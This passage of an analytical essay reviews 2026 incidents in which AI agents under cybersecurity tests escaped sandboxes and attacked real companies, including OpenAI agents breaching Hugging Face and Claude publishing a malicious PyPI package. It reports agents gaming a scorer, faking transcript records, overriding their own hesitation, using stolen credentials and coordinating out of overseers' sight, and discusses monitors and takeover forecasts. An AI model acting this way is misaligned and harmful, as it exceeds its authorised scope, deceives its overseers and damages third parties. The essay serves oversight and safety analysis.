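*Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in August, takes the second position, that reinforcement learning naturally encourages models to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If cheating fools the grader, training strengthens the cheating, even though nobody wanted it.

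Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI, some training runs had rewarded attempts to attack the company's infrastructure or break out of a sandbox. But training can't have rewarded the whole plan against Hugging Face, since the agents had never carried it out before. Cotra thinks they combined habits from training with a general ability to plan.

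On this account, a developer may state a limit clearly and then, without noticing, train the model to ignore it, whereas in the WarGames problem Desai describes, the developer forgets to state the limit.

The newsletter Understanding AI says that safety researchers had warned of such behavior for more than a year, and that critics had called their simulated tests too contrived to predict anything. Attacks on real targets have weakened that criticism considerably. In Desai's favor, the newsletter adds that developers had switched off the usual cybersecurity guardrails in many of the attacks, and that the public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would almost certainly refuse to do the same. But it says this protection probably won't last, because somebody may release a powerful model whose guardrails anyone can remove.

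Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, told Scientific American that developers have billions of dollars at stake in making models behave well, "and they still can't do it." Similar behavior has appeared at several companies, which suggests to Hobbhahn that it is hard to eliminate, rather than a quirk of one company's training.

That's a strong argument against anyone who thinks the fix is trivial, but developers have conflicting incentives. They also want models that don't give up, and Cotra says OpenAI's agents had learned to persist at tasks that looked impossible. A company can badly want obedient agents but want persistent ones more. Hobbhahn claims only that the science is too immature to show whether such behavior is inevitable.

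Martin observes that the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident. This doesn't count against Hobbhahn, because Martin is describing how the agents got online and Hobbhahn is describing what they did next. Companies might easily be able to keep agents from getting online but have no idea how to fix the way they behave once they do.

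*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, states the position most bluntly: "we are losing control of AI agents." It calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human. Its best evidence is that OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, days after the attack had ended, and that a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered it.

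80,000 Hours then argues that a similar swarm might attack a bank or a hospital, and that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The attack alone can't support so large a claim. Hugging Face suffered no major damage, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and the forecast depends on how much more capable future systems become and whether they keep the same tendencies. The organization has ranked this as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it isn't a neutral observer, but that doesn't make its forecast wrong.

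Cotra's assessment deserves more weight because Cotra was one of three investigators who read the agents' transcripts. The investigators came from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to Techdirt. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra compared the attack with the cheating researchers saw six months to a year earlier. That cheating typically involved one agent and lasted minutes, or at most hours. The agents in the attack pursued projects for days, gathered general capabilities in case they proved useful, and sometimes risked their own scores to help the others.

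Cotra wrote in August that, compared with those earlier cheats, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The figure is an expert's impression, since there is no scale for measuring such a change. Cotra expects agents to be capable of running covertly inside an AI company within about six months, but is not forecasting a takeover that soon. The agents might then hide themselves better with the help of newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to the systems they had compromised. Only after that would they be in a position to seize power.

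Cotra also gives the best reason for comfort, which is that the agents barely thought about humans, and those that later got into OpenAI's own systems were so conspicuous that the company quickly shut them down. Cotra suspects this was luck. If the paper about the test had described people checking the logs, the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving people. That is conjecture, but it fits the agents' behavior, since they seem to have got their ideas from the paper.

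People sometimes cite "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI companies' employees, as further support. It came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack. More than 1,200 people had signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. 80,000 Hours later counted 1,386 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi was pleased to note that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

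The letter's signers urge the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as reported in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). This is less than the letter's reputation suggests. The signers are concerned that AI may soon automate AI research, and they want to be able to slow down if necessary. The letter is therefore poor evidence that developers have lost control of their agents. Amodei went further in a separate essay of the same title on September 12, arguing that companies must slow down, and Altman agreed.

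Still, it's odd for people at the most powerful AI companies to ask a government to help them slow down when they could do it themselves. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the likely explanation. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. This is a problem for the strongest part of Desai's thesis, because although each company controls deployment, a company that holds back alone may let a rival take the lead.

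### Breaking in, breaking out and what might come next

Some of the disagreement comes from using "rogue" for events that differ greatly in seriousness. Sourbut (2026) tries to separate them in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, published on October 9. Oliver Sourbut belongs to the camp that had been warning of rogue AI for years, and uses the phrase without embarrassment. The table describes Sourbut's four types.

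| Type | What the AI does | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Enters somebody else's system without permission | Had happened |
| Breaking out | Gets past the barriers around it | Had happened |
| Full escape | Gets away from its developer altogether | Hypothetical |
| Insider infiltration | Subverts an organization from within | Hypothetical |

An agent can break into other systems without having to break out of its own environment, as happened when Anthropic and Meta accidentally left that environment open. Human criminals also break into systems every day. Sourbut puts the damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses.

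The difference between what had happened and what hadn't is important to Desai's argument. After a break-in or a breakout, the developer still owns the computers that run the model and can turn it off. A full escape would take away that ability. Infiltration would make it unreliable, because the people deciding whether to turn the model off might be looking at falsified records. Desai and the pessimists could therefore agree that OpenAI had control over deployment in July 2026 but disagree about how long any developer will keep it.

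The July events came closer to infiltration than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters before the alarm on July 19. Sourbut's description of infiltration as "hypothetical" still seems right if infiltration has to be lasting and covert, since this intrusion was neither. Cotra forecasts that agents will soon be capable of lasting, covert infiltration.

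### Whether the quarrel is only about a word

Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* reports that Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, didn't see the attack as evidence of rogue AI. He thought the models were trying to do well on a test that people had set them and hadn't developed an agenda of their own.

In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström disputes almost none of those facts but calls the "didn't go rogue" framing "deeply misleading." He compares the attack to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity in the process. That AI has no agenda of its own either, and it causes a catastrophe because it pursues its given goal so relentlessly. If "didn't go rogue" is true even of the paperclip maximizer, the phrase isn't reassuring.

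As in the earlier example, let U be the agent's score and V be how much its developer values what the agent did. Suppose the break-in has the highest U, at 0.90, but a V of −1, while honest work has a U of 0.30 and a V of 0.5. "It only optimized its goal" means that the agent chose the action with the highest U. "It was misaligned" means that the agent was aiming at U when the developer wanted V. Both statements are true of the break-in, so neither refutes the other. Trent (2026) comes close to saying this in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, which argues that what safety researchers call rogue or misaligned behavior is an AI doing exactly what somebody told it or allowed it to do.

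People who accept the same facts can draw opposite lessons from them. Furze (2026) says in *Rogue AI* that none of the incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry us. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accuses those who play down the attack of refusing to face its implications. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Häggström reports that a Swedish robotics professor suggested the whole affair might have been a publicity stunt. That's hard to believe, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted to it.

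But Trent's word "obedience" goes too far. A soldier who is ordered to take a hill without entering the village, and who goes through the village to take it, has pursued the objective but disobeyed the order. On the podcast, Patel paraphrased the agents' prompt as an instruction not to cheat and to do the exercise in the way described. If that's accurate, the agents were given a limit and disregarded it in pursuit of a passing score, whereas in the WarGames problem, as Desai describes it, the limit is missing. Whether the agents lacked a limit or disregarded one is a question of fact, and agreeing on a definition of "rogue" won't answer it.

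At least four such disagreements remain:

- **Whether anyone set limits.** Higgins thinks OpenAI left hacking open to the agents that got into government databases. In the Hugging Face attack there was at least a sandbox, and apparently an instruction too.
- **Whether the agents understood them.** An agent that writes "We should not" has at least produced a sentence about a limit, though Newport doubts that such sentences reveal much. In a test that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake, a model might take a real company's server for part of the exercise.
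- **Whether anyone could have enforced them.** Higgins thinks an instruction would have been enough. Newport thinks prompt loops are unpredictable by nature, and Hobbhahn says that nobody currently knows how to get rid of the behavior.
- **Who is to blame.** Hardly anyone blames the software, but people disagree about what the companies did wrong. If control was easy, they were careless not to use it. If it was beyond them, they chose to run agents they couldn't control, which may well be worse. Senator Josh Hawley made a charge of that kind in September, calling it "reckless" of OpenAI to go on testing after it had found that the test environment was compromised.

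## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Two long reports on the attack came out on August 26, 2026. They largely settle whether OpenAI's agents lacked a limit or disregarded one, and the answer differs from one limit to the next. OpenAI's technical report covers the computer systems, the intrusion and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the three outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concentrates on what the agents did and wrote.

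### A test with unsolvable problems

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which has 898 problems. In each problem, the agent has to retrieve hidden text, called a "flag," by exploiting a particular weakness in a program.

Some of the problems have no solution, because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the problems. They didn't intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance which weaknesses are usable. OpenAI's records similarly show that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems (22%), and these accounted for 93% of the problems that agents later discussed with one another.

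About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the investigators call it the "highly-persistent internal model." As far as they could tell, nobody had built it to misbehave or removed its refusals.

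The test had none of the protections that OpenAI's customers get with these models. For customers, separate programs called classifiers screen text and block dangerous hacking requests, and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) tells the model to stay within bounds. In some products, a second model reviews risky commands before they run. OpenAI also had software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct. It ran this on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

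Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store that ran on Artifactory. The store could access the internet to collect software, and agents in separate sandboxes all used it, which made it a possible route from each sandbox to the others and to the internet.

### From the first note to disclosure

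| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents, during training | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's network | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
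| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | OpenAI discovered the administrator access and rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 7–8 | Got back online and started a new message board | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 10 | Found Hugging Face credentials | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
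| July 19 | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The first unauthorized communication resulted from a broken task unrelated to hacking. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents came across notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they didn't have to break into anything to leave the notes. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, traces the breach to a slightly earlier test, on May 7.

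The staff who investigated the June 27 alert connected the suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, after the crash, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It closed the route they had used, withdrew the shared login from new tests and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the old messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and within a day agents were online again through a previously unknown flaw.

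Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its problem was unsolvable posted a request for help on the board. A few hours later, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports "thousands" of agents, which is too high. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board, usually those with unsolvable problems.

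The agents on the board became surprisingly well organized. They set up mailboxes, divided up the work, and developed conventions for asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, so "swarm" is perhaps a better word for them than "team."

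On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours.

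In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access to several computer clusters. They ran code on 41 dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for internal services, including the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets the company hosts for others. The company recognized that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but didn't yet know whose system it was.

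A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them but couldn't identify it. The shutdown was presumably a coincidence, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

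Meanwhile, agents still at work inside OpenAI took over a research cluster on July 19, and a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. OpenAI began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same credentials.

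### What the agents were after

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents broke in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database." The investigators found a stranger motive. By then, the agents on the board already knew how to work out the flag for any problem in the test, so they did not need to steal solutions.

They held the flags back because they expected the test's scorer to include the automated judge they had read about. The instructions also said that an agent would fail if it used anything other than the intended weakness. The agents thought the judge would search their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, for the flag's first appearance. In the board's slang, an agent that had already seen the flag by cheating was "poisoned."

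The agents needed to make cheating look like honest work, and they wanted to know how the scorer operated. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts at the test, or perhaps part of the scorer itself. In a short summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one.

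| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for roughly 60 of them was to understand or reach the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete but not false. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two main motives are hard to tell apart because an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer.

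Since the judge didn't exist, the agents could have submitted their flags on July 9 and got full marks.

Some of the agents' behavior is hard to reconcile with Desai's first premise, that an agent pursues a fixed objective somebody gave it in advance. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, for instance by deliberately risking a crash that would end their run. Long-running agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressured them to make this sacrifice. One reluctant recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective."

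Desai might answer that a poisoned agent often gave up little by making these sacrifices, since it thought its own score was already lost. But that doesn't explain why it helped. OpenAI attributes the help to training in teamwork that carried over to situations where nobody had asked for teamwork. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents' adoption of goals from one another as one of four causes of the incident. If so, a developer could specify an objective and its limits perfectly, and the agent could still pick up a different objective from another agent partway through the task.

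### Falsified records

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain command outputs that agents faked. At first the agents could only add forged text to the real output, but some later found ways to run a different command from the one on record. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but apparently none had succeeded by July 13.

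The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign of agents planning to deceive people, and the clearest examples involved outsiders. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labeled it as routine diagnostics. The agents seem not to have tried to disguise their chains of thought, although anybody who read them would have seen the whole plan. This helped the investigators, who relied heavily on the chains of thought.

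### How the investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The investigators received most of the transcripts on their second and third visits. By the end of the first, OpenAI had given them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators then picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts, so the selection covered only a minority of the attack. The investigators noted this limitation in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. This time they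 could trace 93 out of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them. They learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified records.

The terms were still restrictive. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dates from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behavior arose in training, and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

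OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from chains of thought and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

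A more unusual weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One didn't make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators never caught an assistant lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if one had.

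The number of messages and the order of events are therefore much more reliable than the figures on motives. Desai's thesis is about OpenAI's own conduct, and the evidence on that comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their job.

### Limits stated and limits assumed

The agents ran into four main limits, and OpenAI had set them in quite different ways.

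| Limit | How OpenAI set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the intended weakness | An instruction, with failure as the stated penalty | Agents disregarded it and tried to hide this |
| Stay off the internet | Technical barriers | Agents got past them through unknown flaws |
| Work alone | Separate sandboxes, but a shared software store | Agents left messages in the store |
| Leave other companies alone | Apparently just assumed | Agents recognized the limit, and most crossed it |

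The last row is the best example of Desai's WarGames problem. In describing the instructions, the investigators mention only the rule about the intended weakness, and neither report mentions a rule against breaking into other companies, which anybody could have written in one sentence. The third row is nearly as good an example. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but as the investigators understand it, nobody had designed Artifactory to keep its users apart.

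But the agents seem to have understood the missing rule even though it wasn't written down. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. The investigators scanned only a sample of transcripts for such remarks, but they found many, and they found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of its task.

An explicit instruction might still have helped, because a model may respond more strongly to one than to its own inference. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often models broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This gives some support to Desai, and to Higgins, who thought an instruction would be enough. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the software along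 with the instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. Applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave seven. Those seven would have had far less help, but a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.

The first row is the hardest for Desai to explain. OpenAI set a very clear limit by telling the agents which method to use and what would happen if they used another. In the earlier arithmetic, an agent that is penalized only when caught can either obey or avoid getting caught. The agents on the board tried to avoid getting caught. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a judge they thought would enforce the rule. Without the rule and the paper's description of a check, many of them might have submitted their flags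 on July 9 and stopped there.

Desai could reasonably say that a rule nobody enforces isn't a proper limit, and OpenAI didn't enforce this one. On that view, specifying limits has to include building a check that detects violations and that a very capable agent can't fool. That is much more work than writing down what the agent may not do, and the agents had spent days trying to defeat this kind of check.

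### Agents that hesitated

Many agents questioned the attack before joining it. One noted that hacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent resumed as if someone in charge had given it permission. OpenAI has since started training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

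A few agents refused to take part. The investigators describe one that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes others, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Newport declined to read another agent's statement, "We should not," as evidence of a guilty conscience. Whether or not it was, the agent's behavior matched its words, since OpenAI says it also refused. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

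Other agents were inconsistent about what they refused to do. One kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials but wouldn't delete or restart the company's servers because of what investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks". Another asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner from a hacked machine and politely request access. An agent with the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access.

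No agent told a human what it had seen. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered raising the alarm. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." The test ran automatically, so no human was in the conversation, and the agents didn't look for another way to report it.

These hesitations suggest that the agents had some information about limits, but they do little to show that anyone could rely on an agent's scruples. When hundreds of agents share their discoveries, a few refusals hardly slow the group, because the others already have whatever the refusing agent would have contributed.

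### OpenAI's own mistakes

Some of the mistakes date from training. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular time, although the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer it was running on and used it to change the post's time. The training process still rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, so while the company was trying to teach the model to finish its work, it was also teaching it that getting past barriers was part of the work.

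OpenAI made it worse by giving persistent agents unsolvable problems and a lot of time. Agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some problems might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the 198 that none of its models had solved, or rewarded agents for reporting that a problem was broken. It now plans to train its models to stop and report broken problems.

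OpenAI missed earlier warnings. Its staff saw some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The company says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't realize how significant the message board was. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a blog post published the same day as the report, the company wrote "should have" instead of "could have."

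It is also hard to defend the decision to run the tests without monitoring. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the hacking it was trying to measure. But software that reads chains of thought can raise an alarm without interfering with the agent at all. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. (That monitor has the benefit of hindsight, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the attack. The version it had in early July might have done worse.)

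All of this supports Desai's main complaint. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, has a photo caption saying that the agents "escaped [OpenAI's] control." The agents did escape containment, but OpenAI kept control of deployment throughout. On June 27, its staff were looking at the right test, knew about the message board and could have stopped the run without any advance in computer science.

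The evidence on containment is more mixed. In early July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another in less than a day. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now advises that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust," and is building several independent barriers in the hope that an agent won't get through all of them.

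But the principles OpenAI broke were old. Its report lists giving each program as little access as possible and keeping systems separate among the "core security fundamentals." Artifactory, a shared software store with a route to the internet, fit poorly with both, though it was convenient for the agents' legitimate work. OpenAI repaired Artifactory and put it back into service after the July 5 alert. After the July 19 alert, it cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory and then removed the service from its test environment altogether.

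## Incidents at Anthropic, Google and on government websites

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a barrier before they could reach Hugging Face, but most of the other agents on Desai's list met no barrier. They were taking hacking tests on machines with a working internet connection. The companies that ordered the tests didn't know about the connection. In the government website cases, by contrast, the known task was research, and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

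### Claude's four break-ins

After OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them in detail. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, provided the test environments.

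Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, but they had their usual safety training.

In one exercise, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

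Anthropic says that models that recognized a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But in its description of the incident, Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two runs are the hardest to explain as honest mistakes.

Claude Mythos 5 went to much more trouble. It found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and eventually found a free email provider that worked.

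The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that it wasn't on the real internet. It didn't recognize the organizations that certified its connections as secure, and it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the whole thing. Both were genuine. (Presumably most of the text it had learned from was older.)

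Even a sincere belief that it was in a simulation wouldn't justify the model's attack. Suppose capturing the flag gains 1 point and releasing malware to real people loses 20. An agent that is 90% sure it's in a simulation should still expect to lose 2 points by publishing, twice the most it could gain. Anthropic also considers the model's behavior less than ideal, whatever the model believed. By September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most, although the company had rated the impact of Opus 4.7's attack as the most serious of the three.

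The last of the three models, an internal research model, couldn't reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

This was also the newest of the three models, and Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, though it acknowledges that three isolated incidents can't establish this. A fourth break-in, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, complicates this pattern. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four models. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), that model gained administrator access to an outside system, altered settings and read personal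 information. But it worried Anthropic less than Mythos 5 did, because it believed the test authorized all this and tried to abandon the task when it realized that it couldn't reach its target.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Anthropic has therefore found four break-ins in total, but its method had already missed one and may have missed others.

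### One faulty test at several companies

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular was running. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found credentials in a public repository and used them. Because Irregular is the same outside tester as before, Google's case is not independent confirmation that every developer has the same problem.

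Google responded in a statement by Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini mistook the three websites for part of the authorized test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. Google also said that the incidents caused no damage and that it didn't consider them misalignment.

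If Google's account is accurate, that's a fair use of the word. An agent that wants to attack only authorized targets, and mistakes a real company for one, has a false belief rather than a bad goal. Its behavior after learning the truth is a good test of which it has. By Google's account, Gemini passed this test, and by Anthropic's, Opus 4.7 failed it. But Google has an obvious interest in the answer, and its public statement is much less detailed than Anthropic's report. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers in late July, yet Google confirmed the break-ins only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

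Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the scenario in which the company's name matched a real domain. In this scenario, a model had to help a malicious employee steal the company's data. Irregular's engineers had checked that the name was free, but they missed the real domain because it was obscure. Models from several developers then attacked the same poorly secured website, and one also went on to another site with a somewhat similar name.

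OpenAI was one of the affected customers. OpenAI (2026) said on August 4 that its model believed it had no internet access, exploited a basic flaw in the real site, and used credentials it found there. Meta disclosed a similar case, but it is poorly documented in public. IBM, citing Reuters, reports that a testing mistake gave a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular was also running that test, and said it involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

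Anyone who adds up the companies' disclosures will therefore probably count the same website several times. These cases are weak evidence that developers can't build a secure sandbox, because they mostly reflect one mistake by one contractor. Hobbhahn's point about the models still holds, since several developers' models targeted the wrong company when they were able to.

The models rarely left the simulation, even though nothing was keeping them there. Irregular says it happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July figures are similar, at six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

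It isn't clear how accidental the internet connection was. Irregular calls it unintentional, but also argues that such tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* describes the access as permitted. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If that's right, there may have been no wrong setting to find, only a difference between the test Anthropic described to Claude and the one Irregular was running.

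Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and ordinary security software flags most of what the model is supposed to do. That is a real difficulty for tests that allow internet access, but a test meant to be offline needs a much simpler alarm that goes off when any traffic leaves the test environment. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

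### The Medicare portal and other government sites

In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, which an agency called Services Australia runs.

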